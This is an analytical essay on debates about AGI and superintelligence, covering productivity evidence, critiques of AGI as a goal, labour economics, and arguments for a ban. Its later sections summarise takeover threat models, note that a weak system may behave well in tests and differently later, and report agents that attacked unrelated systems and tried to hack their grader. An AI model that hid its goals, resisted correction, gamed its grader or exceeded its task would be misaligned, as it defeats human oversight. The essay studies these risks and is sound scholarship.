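Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human work at the later stages, and estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. In the two-input formula used earlier for research labour and computing power, this means ρ = −3. If the inputs have equal weights and one stays fixed, multiplying the other by 2.8 raises output by 24 per cent, and increasing it without limit raises output by only 26 per cent. So once AI has nearly tripled the amount of code, adding more raises output very little unless reviewing, testing and deciding also speed up.

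The gains shrank again when the software reached the public. The number of new apps grew in most of the four marketplaces the economists examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of them. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find the good ones, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

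These results strongly support the bottleneck argument for the years up to 2026. They are weaker evidence about the future, because the elasticity reflects which stages still needed people, and AI had already begun to take over reviewing at the company He and colleagues studied. A 30 per cent rise in releases is also large by the standards of most technologies, even though it is much smaller than a seventeenfold rise in lines of code.

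### The case that AI is abnormal

In their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander and his colleagues argue that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. A hospital had to negotiate, pay for and install a sepsis predictor, whereas a doctor can just open ChatGPT. They cite surveys finding that 76 per cent of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and that use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Alexander, who is a doctor, finds the medical figure believable.

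Such surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, including many who use it very little. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only minutes a week on Amazon. The programmer studies are better evidence than either figure, and they partly support both sides. Developers' output of code grew much faster than their releases did. But a whole company reorganised its work enough to double its pull requests in ten months, while the benefits of electrification took decades to arrive.

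The reply also questions whether AI needs decades of practice to learn to drive. Teenagers learn in a few months, so the delay may be due to current systems learning inefficiently from data, which could improve. A commenter who otherwise agrees with the reply points out that a teenager already has a body and reflexes shaped by millions of years of evolution. Still, a system that needed a tenth as many miles to learn would need much less time on the road, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no reason to think learning cannot become that efficient.

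Alexander and his colleagues then argue that rapid change does not require everyone to adopt AI. In their scenario, the users who matter are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and use their own newest models at once, so the bottlenecks that slow adoption in a hospital would hardly affect an intelligence explosion. The superintelligence it produced could help its owners remove the remaining obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut bureaucracy.

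The last step assumes that superior intelligence would give a system power over officials, which is much of what is in dispute. The drug figures also show that some delays would remain even without the rules, because patients' bodies take time to respond. But officials could relax the rules without superhuman persuasion, as they did for vaccines in 2020.

Narayanan and Kapoor left the military out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. In the "AI 2027" scenario, the US Defense Department signs large contracts with AI companies in late 2026. The department actually signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier.

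## Arguments that general intelligence is the wrong research goal

Several critics argue that AGI is the wrong research goal even if it is within reach. They say it has no agreed definition, so nobody can tell whether a project brings it closer. They also say that pursuing it can draw money and talent away from more useful work, or reward people for raising a score that has little to do with what anyone wanted. Most of these objections apply to superintelligence too.

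### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed version of this argument in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, where a north-star goal is one that guides a whole field. They describe six "traps" that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
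| Illusion of consensus | People share a word and assume that they share a goal | OpenAI's public definition of AGI concerns doing economically valuable work, but it reportedly agreed with Microsoft on a test of $100 billion in profits |
| Supercharging bad science | Researchers make claims too vague for any result to refute | One team took a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
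| Presuming value-neutrality | A choice about what matters passes for a technical one | Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence leaves out which abilities society should want |
| Goal lottery | Luck or money picks the goal, whatever its merits | Researchers chase top scores on benchmarks that poorly predict performance in real use |
| Generality debt | Developers call a tool "general" and put off deciding what it is for | Engineers struggle to test a "universal algorithm", because it has no standard operating conditions |
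| Normalised exclusion | A few insiders choose goals that affect everyone | Top universities have a fraction of the computing power of large companies, so the companies set the direction |

Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, so that outsiders can check whether a system achieves them. They also want researchers to pursue many goals by many methods, for example by dividing computing power among them instead of spending most of it on AGI. Finally, they recommend giving more people a say, including users, the workers who label data and experts in other fields. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, used to work on assistive technology, where the goal is to help people rather than to build AGI. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that policymakers should ask what a system is meant to be useful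 for and what its makers must demonstrate to show that it is.

The examples show that the traps exist, but not that AGI makes them worse. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in the section on bad science also exists independently of AGI. Showing that AGI aggravates them would require comparing research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't, which the paper doesn't do. The paper also proposes that if the field must have one overall goal, it should be "the support and benefit of human beings", which is a worthy aim but even vaguer than AGI.

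### Attempts at a better goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that AGI only needs a better definition. They cannot rule this out, but they doubt that a better definition would end the hype, because people already project both utopias and disasters onto the term.

Later in 2025, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scored AI models on ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 per cent of the total. The abilities included reasoning, mathematics, working memory, vision and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

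This largely answers the complaint that AGI is undefined, but the equal weights are still a choice about what matters. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage and shrinking the other nine equally would cut GPT-5's score from 57 to 51 per cent. Under the original weights, a system that scored zero for long-term memory storage and full marks in everything else would get 90 per cent, though it could not learn a job over several months as a new employee does. A score of 100 requires full marks in all ten abilities, whatever the weights. The definition is therefore more useful for identifying AGI than for measuring how far away it is.

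In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, want to drop the term AGI. Like Kelly and Chollet, they argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, plays badly by a computer's standards. They would replace AGI with a system that can learn to outperform people at any human task, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

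Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, had already replied that this view of human intelligence confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "extremely general" because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that real people have little of each. They are right, but the usual definitions of AGI require only the breadth that people actually have. The goal they propose instead is also more ambitious than AGI, because a system that could quickly learn to beat people at every human task would soon be a superintelligence.

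### Bender on the term "artificial intelligence"

A more radical objection is that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project and argues that it was a marketing term from the start. It grouped research on programming languages, neural networks and other problems, and set them apart from the rival field of cybernetics. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match faces and generate text. Bender says these separate systems "are all purpose-built", and that using a single name for them creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly.

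The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar point in the AAAI's 2025 report. Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* quotes his comparison, which he borrowed from Narayanan and Kapoor. He likens the word "AI" to "vehicle" in a language that has no other noun for bicycles, skateboards and everything else that moves people.

Bender's description fits AlphaFold, Go programs and product recommendations, but not the leading language models. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 on writing, mathematics, images and sound, and GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 although nobody had built it to play them. Bender distinguishes three kinds of generality. A system may work on new data of a familiar kind, a training method may work for many tasks, or an algorithm may learn as flexibly as people do. Current models fall between the second and the third, because a single trained model, not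 just a training method, works for many unrelated tasks.

Her practical advice holds despite this. A chatbot's success at proving theorems is no evidence that another program can predict from a photograph whether someone is a criminal, even though people call both AI. Anyone who buys or regulates such a program needs evidence about that program.

### General models against specialists

Recent tests suggest that generality is more than a sales pitch, because models built for one field often do no better there than general ones. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that requires models to combine scientific knowledge with visual evidence from experiments. Four models specialised in science averaged 25.0 per cent, against 37.3 per cent for 24 general ones. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) reports that general models with modest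 extra training frequently matched or beat specialised ones at interpreting medical images.

Specialised models still have some advantages. In *PsychiatryBench* (2025), Google's medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5 per cent, close to the roughly 80 per cent scored by two much larger general models, and beat nearly all the general models at identifying specific disorders. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) proposes that a general model coordinate the work, specialised models read scans and physiological signals, and clinicians take part in the decisions.

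These comparisons are not entirely fair to the specialists, which are often smaller and older than the general models they compete with. But MedGemma is a version of Google's general model Gemma 3 with extra medical training, so it too came from research on general models. AlphaFold is a better example in favor of purpose-built systems, and none of these tests included a rival to it. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on experts' knowledge, but they argue that a system will still predict protein shapes better if it does nothing else.

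*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, a paper from August 2026, argues that the value of general intelligence is not established on evolutionary timescales, and that this should make people less sure they want to build it. But survival over millions of years is a strange test for a research goal, because it ranks bacteria, which have lasted far longer than people, above a species that can develop vaccines.

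### The case against competing with people

While the critics so far mostly object that AGI is vague, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to its direction in *How AI Fails Us*. They argue that the leading laboratories are committed to the view that machines should compete with people, work without them, and come from a small group that controls a great deal of money. As an example of the last, they cite Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. They calculate that the Soviet planning agency directed roughly as much investment per employee in 1975. The comparison is weak because OpenAI's customers could refuse its product.

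Their economic argument contrasts displacement, in which machines take over people's tasks, with reinstatement, in which technology creates new tasks for people. In the United States the two roughly balanced from 1947 to 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. Displacement then exceeded reinstatement, and the share fell. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and Pascual Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in wage inequality to automation. Siddarth and her co-authors acknowledge that most of this automation did not use what people now call AI, so the figures show how technology can affect wages, not how AGI would.

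They also argue that matching human performance is the least productive target. In their view, machines replace people only when they perform near the human level, because a machine far below it replaces nobody and one far above it does things that people never could. They are right about machines far below the human level, but machines far above it can replace people too. Electronic calculators were thousands of times faster than the clerks who did calculations by hand, and ended their occupation.

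Siddarth and her colleagues want funders to support many approaches that extend what people do together, and cite Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with online democracy as examples. They call AlphaFold a good use of AI because it does something that people do badly and helps medical researchers with the rest of their work. But AlphaFold came from DeepMind, whose plan, in Hassabis's words, was to "solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else". Pursuing general intelligence did not stop DeepMind from building a specialised tool, though laboratories with less money may have to choose between the two.

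They also approve of Copilot, a programming assistant, which they contrast with GPT-3. OpenAI had made Copilot's model by training a descendant of GPT-3 on computer code. So the pursuit of general systems produced a tool of the kind they wanted, and later models of the same family also write software without a person working alongside them.

### The Turing trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, made the best-known version of the economic objection. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that too many engineers have since tried to build machines that imitate people, when they could have built machines that do what people cannot. Machines that imitate people substitute for workers, who then lose their bargaining power. Economists call a machine a complement if it makes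 workers more valuable, the way a bulldozer makes its driver more valuable.

For example, suppose an engineer invents a machine that produces goods worth $300 a day but needs a skilled operator, who could earn $100 a day elsewhere. Without an operator, the machine's owner gets nothing, so the two gain $200 a day by working together. If they split that gain equally, the operator gets $200 in total and the owner gets $100. If the engineer instead invents a machine that produces the same amount without an operator, the owner has no reason to share anything.

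| | Machine that needs an operator | Machine that runs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's daily income | $200 | $100 or less |
| Owner's daily income | $100 | $300 |

The worker gets less than $100 in the second case if similar machines have put many other people out of work, because they all compete for the remaining jobs. Total income may still be higher than in the first case. A tax of $200 on the owner, paid to a worker who found no job, would leave both as well off as with the first machine. Brynjolfsson accepts that redistribution could work in principle. But he worries that people the economy no longer needs could not stop the owners from ending it later, whereas the operator of the first machine can refuse to work.

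The example also shows that the argument leaves out a condition: workers must be scarce as well as necessary to gain much from a machine. If thousands of people can operate the first machine, the owner can hire any of them for little more than $100, and the machine enriches mainly its owner even though it complements their labor.

Brynjolfsson thinks markets and governments favour replacing workers with machines too much. He imagines two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second pays no payroll tax and has no workers to pay income tax. In 2021 the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. He wants to remove this imbalance rather than slow down technology.

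He also argues that imitation creates less wealth. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine. This argument applies to machines that only copy existing jobs, but it has little force against a superintelligence, which could also invent new goods. The argument about bargaining is stronger for a superintelligence, because a machine that did nearly everything better than people would leave few jobs like the operator's.

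### What payrolls show so far

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the best evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job loss, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers. The gap for young workers had widened steadily since they first reported it in August 2025.

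An earlier version is more relevant to the Turing trap. As Wladawsky-Berger (2026) summarises it, entry-level employment fell where AI mostly automated work, but not where it mostly helped people do their work. The economists suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than the unwritten knowledge that comes with experience, and young workers have more of the first kind.

Other economists doubt that AI is the cause. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a study that found job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release and at about the time interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors answer in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their comparison by age supports this, because higher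 rates should also hurt older workers in the same occupations.

The pattern fits the first step of Brynjolfsson's argument, that workers lose out where machines can substitute for them. It is not evidence for the later steps, because payroll data on employment don't show whether the owners of AI gained what young workers lost, or whether those gains brought them political power.

### Automation that helps other workers

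Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) reply in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one person's task can make another person more valuable. Satellite navigation automated the route-finding that London taxi drivers spend years learning, which reduced the value of their knowledge but let many people without it drive for a living. They argue that the effect on inequality depends more on whose tasks are automated than on whether automation happens at all.

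This weakens the advice not to build machines that imitate people, since an engineer cannot tell from a machine's design whom it will help. But the reply depends on people having other tasks to do. When AI automated only route-finding, people still had to drive, but AI that also drives leaves them nothing to do in that job. Superintelligence would by definition leave few mental tasks that people do better.

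Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, objects that the distinction between automating and assisting is too vague to guide anyone. For example, a nineteenth-century knitting frame assisted its operator but put several other craftsmen out of work. He also asks whether the machines in an Amazon warehouse assist the workers or the other way around. He blames an economic system that concentrates the gains from automation, and asks why people object to automating office work after accepting automation in factories.

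Siddarth and colleagues anticipated the argument that capitalism is the real problem. They pointed out that social media companies maximise clicks, which are a poor measure of long-term profit, so optimising whatever is easy to count causes harm apart from the profit motive. That is a good reason to choose measures carefully, but who should get the income from automation is still a question for tax and labour law, whatever researchers aim at.

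### Defending a vague goal

Gonçalves also defends the goal itself. McCarthy, Minsky and other founders of the field took from Turing the loose aim of making machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent. Because this aim specified no particular task or technique, researchers could change both without giving it up. He credits the work that followed with two scientific discoveries: that models improve in characteristic ways once their data and computing power pass certain thresholds, and that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules.

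Other sciences have done well with vague goals. Biologists searched for the nature of the gene for decades before they knew what genes were made of, and a strict early definition might have misled them. But they also had exact tests, such as counting how many offspring inherited a trait. Their history supports combining a loose overall aim with precise smaller ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend something similar when they ask for specific goals. The remaining disagreement is over whether the loose aim should be AGI.

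A practical argument for AGI is that narrow systems fail when something unexpected happens. Brynjolfsson grants that human-like intelligence does better in unusual circumstances, and that building it could help people understand their own minds. He and Gary Marcus both worked with Hendrycks on defining AGI, but doing so did not mean endorsing it as the field's main goal. Most of the researchers in the AAAI's survey preferred to aim for an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. A laboratory could follow that preference and still build general models, as long as it judged each one by its effects on the people who use it or compete with it rather than by how close it came to AGI.

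## Arguments against building superintelligence even if it can be built

Most people who want to stop work on superintelligence think engineers could build it, and many expect it soon. They therefore disagree with most of the critics who doubt that it can be built or that it would be very powerful. If Pinker is right that every intelligent system has weaknesses, there is much less to fear from superintelligence and less reason to ban it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to stay in control, oppose limits on who may build advanced AI, partly because such limits would leave only a few people or organizations in control of it.

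There are four main arguments against building a superintelligence. They concern different dangers, and a remedy for one danger can make another worse.

### Loss of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with him, make the most uncompromising case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline it runs:

1. Developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Nobody can read a system's goals from the billions of numbers that training produces, or write in different ones.
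2. A system that developers make this way will end up with goals other than the ones they intended.
3. Greater intelligence will not correct those goals, because a very intelligent system can pursue almost any goal.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, matter and computers, and without people who might interfere.
5. A superintelligence could take what it needed, and everyone would die as a result.

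Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers would get only one attempt at giving a superintelligence the right goals. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals could stop anyone from correcting it.

The main support offered for premise 2 is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sugar, because sugar supplied energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners that supply none. But unlike evolution, developers can test a system and retrain it. Even so, a weak system may behave well in tests because it needs its makers' approval, and behave differently once it no longer does.

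Philosophers call premise 3 the orthogonality thesis. The LessWrong post *Will artificial superintelligence kill us?* points out that if it is false, more intelligent systems might adopt better goals. Another post, *Why ASI alignment is hard*, gives the example of a superintelligence that is asked to end all human suffering and does so by killing everyone painlessly. But even today's language models can tell that nobody who makes this request wants that. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, but doubt that it would care.

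There is some evidence that trained systems can pursue the wrong goals. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to do. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, so the incident supports premise 2 much more than premise 5, which depends on how much power intelligence brings, a disputed question.

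The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). Being 95 per cent sure of the conclusion would require being about 99 per cent sure of each premise. The book's title is therefore a stronger claim than the argument can support, but the case for a ban needs less certainty, just as a regulator would refuse to license an aircraft with a one-in-three chance of crashing.

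### Destructive knowledge

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the debate about control misses a larger danger. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that a superintelligence that obeyed people perfectly would still endanger them:

1. Deep knowledge of nature serves good and bad ends alike. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons.
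2. A superintelligence would speed up discovery, including the discovery of "recipes for ruin". Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, defines these as simple, cheap recipes that would let a small group do catastrophic damage.
3. Safeguards inside AI systems will not contain such knowledge. Armed forces and others will want versions without safeguards, and removing them is cheap. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to make an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.
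4. Some people would use the knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, made nerve gas and tried to bring about the end of the world.
5. Defences arrive more slowly than discoveries, because they depend on laws, institutions and cooperation.

The danger grows quickly with the number of people who have the means. Suppose that N groups could each cause a catastrophe, and that each does so in a given year with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

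1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each group independently poses a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the combined yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent with ten groups and 63 per cent with 10,000. Fewer than ten countries have nuclear weapons today.

Nielsen also thinks much alignment work increases the danger. Training ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers made it polite enough to become a hugely popular product, and its success helped start the race towards superintelligence. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares aligned AI to "safe" matches. Societies prevent fires by making buildings and materials harder to burn, not by putting safeguards on matches, and in 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety.

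The weakest point is premise 2, because nobody knows of a recipe for ruin. Nielsen admits that whether people believe such recipes exist depends largely on their training, and that physicists and chemists find them more plausible than economists do. He also says it is hard to give a convincing example, because people would not need a superintelligence to discover any recipe they can already describe. Knowing a recipe may also not be enough to carry it out. At least two people have worked out plausible designs for homemade nuclear weapons, but as far as anyone knows nobody has built one, probably because governments control the fissile material.

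Nielsen himself raises another objection, which is that better laws and institutions have reduced violence over the past few centuries even though technology gave individuals more destructive power. He doubts that laws and institutions can improve fast enough to keep up with a superintelligence. He wants more people to work on defences and governance outside the AI companies, but he does not conclude that governments should ban superintelligence.

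### Concentrated power

One argument is that superintelligence could give a handful of people power that nobody else could take from them. Rulers and company owners depend on other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, workers can strike and officials can resign. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner could do most of these people's work, so the owner would no longer need them to cooperate. Few organisations can afford to build such a system, and the first to succeed could use it to extend its lead.

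Brynjolfsson argues that workers have bargaining power when owners need them, because they can refuse to work. The same is true of citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to keep its people educated, healthy or content. Better alignment does not help, because a perfectly obedient system would carry out orders that a soldier might refuse.

The assumption about the lead is the most doubtful. Several companies are building similar systems at about the same time, and if none gets far ahead, power stays divided. Zuckerberg wants to go further and give everyone a superintelligence. But this would also give one to every group like Aum Shinrikyo, which is what Nielsen fears. Spreading superintelligence widely therefore reduces the danger of tyranny but increases the danger of catastrophe. A few providers could serve everyone under strict public control, as electricity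 companies do, but if the argument is right, no existing institution could control a superintelligence's owner.

### Consent and self-government

The objection from consent doesn't depend on disaster being likely:

1. People have a right to a say in any decision that puts their lives at serious risk or permanently changes how they are governed.
2. Building a superintelligence would do at least one of these things.
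3. A few companies are going ahead without giving people a say.
4. So the companies should stop until the public agrees.

One reply is that the inventors of printing and the internet did not ask permission either, but unlike some AI developers, they did not believe their inventions might kill everyone. It is also unclear how eight billion people could consent to anything, and a ban would affect people who never agreed to it, such as a patient a superintelligence might have cured. Elected governments could already forbid the work, so their inaction might count as permission, but few voters have had the chance to decide the question.

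Losing self-government is a separate concern, because people could consent to it. Even if a superintelligence made better decisions than any parliament, people who only received its decisions would no longer govern themselves. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that this could happen without a formal handover. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his prediction that finance, politics and science may become too complicated for anyone to understand.

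People governed by a superintelligence would have only its goodwill to rely on. People who lose power can still live well, as many aristocrats did after losing much of theirs during the industrial revolution. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and they kept a vote and the protection of the law.

### The dispute among AI leaders in November 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly in late November 2026 about handing decisions to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were unnamed. She also cited an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

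Mills collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that democracies might need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

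Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, but a spokesperson for the company responded that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports him saying that AI should remain subject to democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they praised human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does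 not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

Most of those remarks concern tasks, so they are consistent with his denial. Distributing an economy's resources is closer to governing, but he had offered it as one possibility, not a recommendation. His distinction is clear for driving but much less so for setting interest rates or deciding which patients a hospital treats first. Crash statistics can show that a machine drives better than people because nearly everyone agrees that crashes are bad. People disagree about what a tax system is for, so they can't use statistics to settle who should pay more tax.

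### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 opponents of superintelligence gathered behind a short public demand. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until two conditions hold:

- there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- there is "strong public buy-in".

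The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, stressed how varied the others were. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* counted five Nobel laureates, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the actor Stephen Fry. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 collected through the campaign group Ekō.

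An earlier letter from the institute, in March 2023, asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The 2025 statement has no end date, and it does not define how much agreement counts as "broad" or "strong". If scientists never agree, the ban becomes permanent. But people who want superintelligence eventually can sign the statement, as can people who never want it.

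### What the opinion poll asked

The institute published a poll at the same time. For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. They then read about "superhuman AI", which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They rated the benefits and risks of each, and later chose among answers about how companies should develop it:

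| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
| Answers the pollsters classed as ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The institute's headline figure of 64 per cent is the sum of the first two answers about superhuman AI. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, read it as the share of people who agree with the statement, but public buy-in was not part of either answer. More than half of the 64 per cent would accept superhuman AI once somebody had shown it to be safe.

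The wording may have influenced the answers. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI in which proponents expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". It included the disputed claim, attributed to many AI researchers, that the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. On a separate question, Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety is proven. But 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37 per cent supported both.

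People who knew more about AI's current abilities opposed superhuman AI more often. Seventy-two per cent of those with high scores chose one of the two cautious answers, compared with 49 per cent of those with low scores. But the score partly measured awareness of the dangers, because the pollsters gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown. People who called themselves advanced or expert in AI were more supportive of fast development.

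The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), based on a later poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found that a majority preferred measures for safe deployment to both an outright ban and no rules at all.

### Proposed alternatives

Many opponents of superintelligence want to keep narrower AI. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that AGI would lead to an uncontrollable superintelligence. He would forbid systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, but allow tools that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold would be legal, for example, because it is very good at one task and does nothing else. The drawback is that general models now often beat specialised models even at the tasks those models were built for, and a tool without autonomy still needs a person to run the project.

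Bengio's alternative, which he calls Scientist AI, would be very intelligent but would have no goals and take no actions. He and his colleagues described it in February 2025, and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. One part of the system proposes theories to explain the data. Another answers questions using all the plausible theories, weighting each by its probability.

This weighing would let the system act as a guard on other AI. Suppose that an agent asks to take some action. A theory with a 90 per cent probability puts the chance of serious harm at 0.1 per cent, and a theory with a 10 per cent probability puts it at 30 per cent. The combined chance is

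0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 3.1 per cent

A guard with a limit of 1 per cent would block the action, but a system that relied only on the most likely theory would allow it.

Bengio's proposal would require companies to give up the agents they most want to sell. It is also easy to undo, because someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best serve some goal and having a simple program carry out each answer. A system that honestly explained nature to anyone who asked could still reveal ways to cause a catastrophe, so it would need limits on who could use it and for what.

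Microsoft wants to keep the word "superintelligence" but restrict its meaning. In November 2025 Suleyman proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would always serve people and have limited autonomy, with medicine as a leading example. In September 2026 the company published a draft code for its models, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules.

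These rules give up some performance for control, but it is much easier to write a rule than to train a model to follow it, which is the problem Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also does little about concentrated power, since a model that always obeys Microsoft's customers adds to the power they already have. A superhuman medical system would be too narrow to count as a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

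### Cures, rivals and the wording of a ban

The most direct reply to all these critics is that more people would die if development stopped. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also expects much faster economic growth.

About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence could prevent half of these deaths, delaying it by a year would lose roughly 30 million lives, or about 0.37 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 per cent, and that a year of safety research would lower it to 9, should therefore accept the delay, while someone who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 should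 not. The estimate of 30 million is generous, because clinical trials would hold back many cures anyway and narrower tools could supply some of them. Counting future generations would further strengthen the case for delay.

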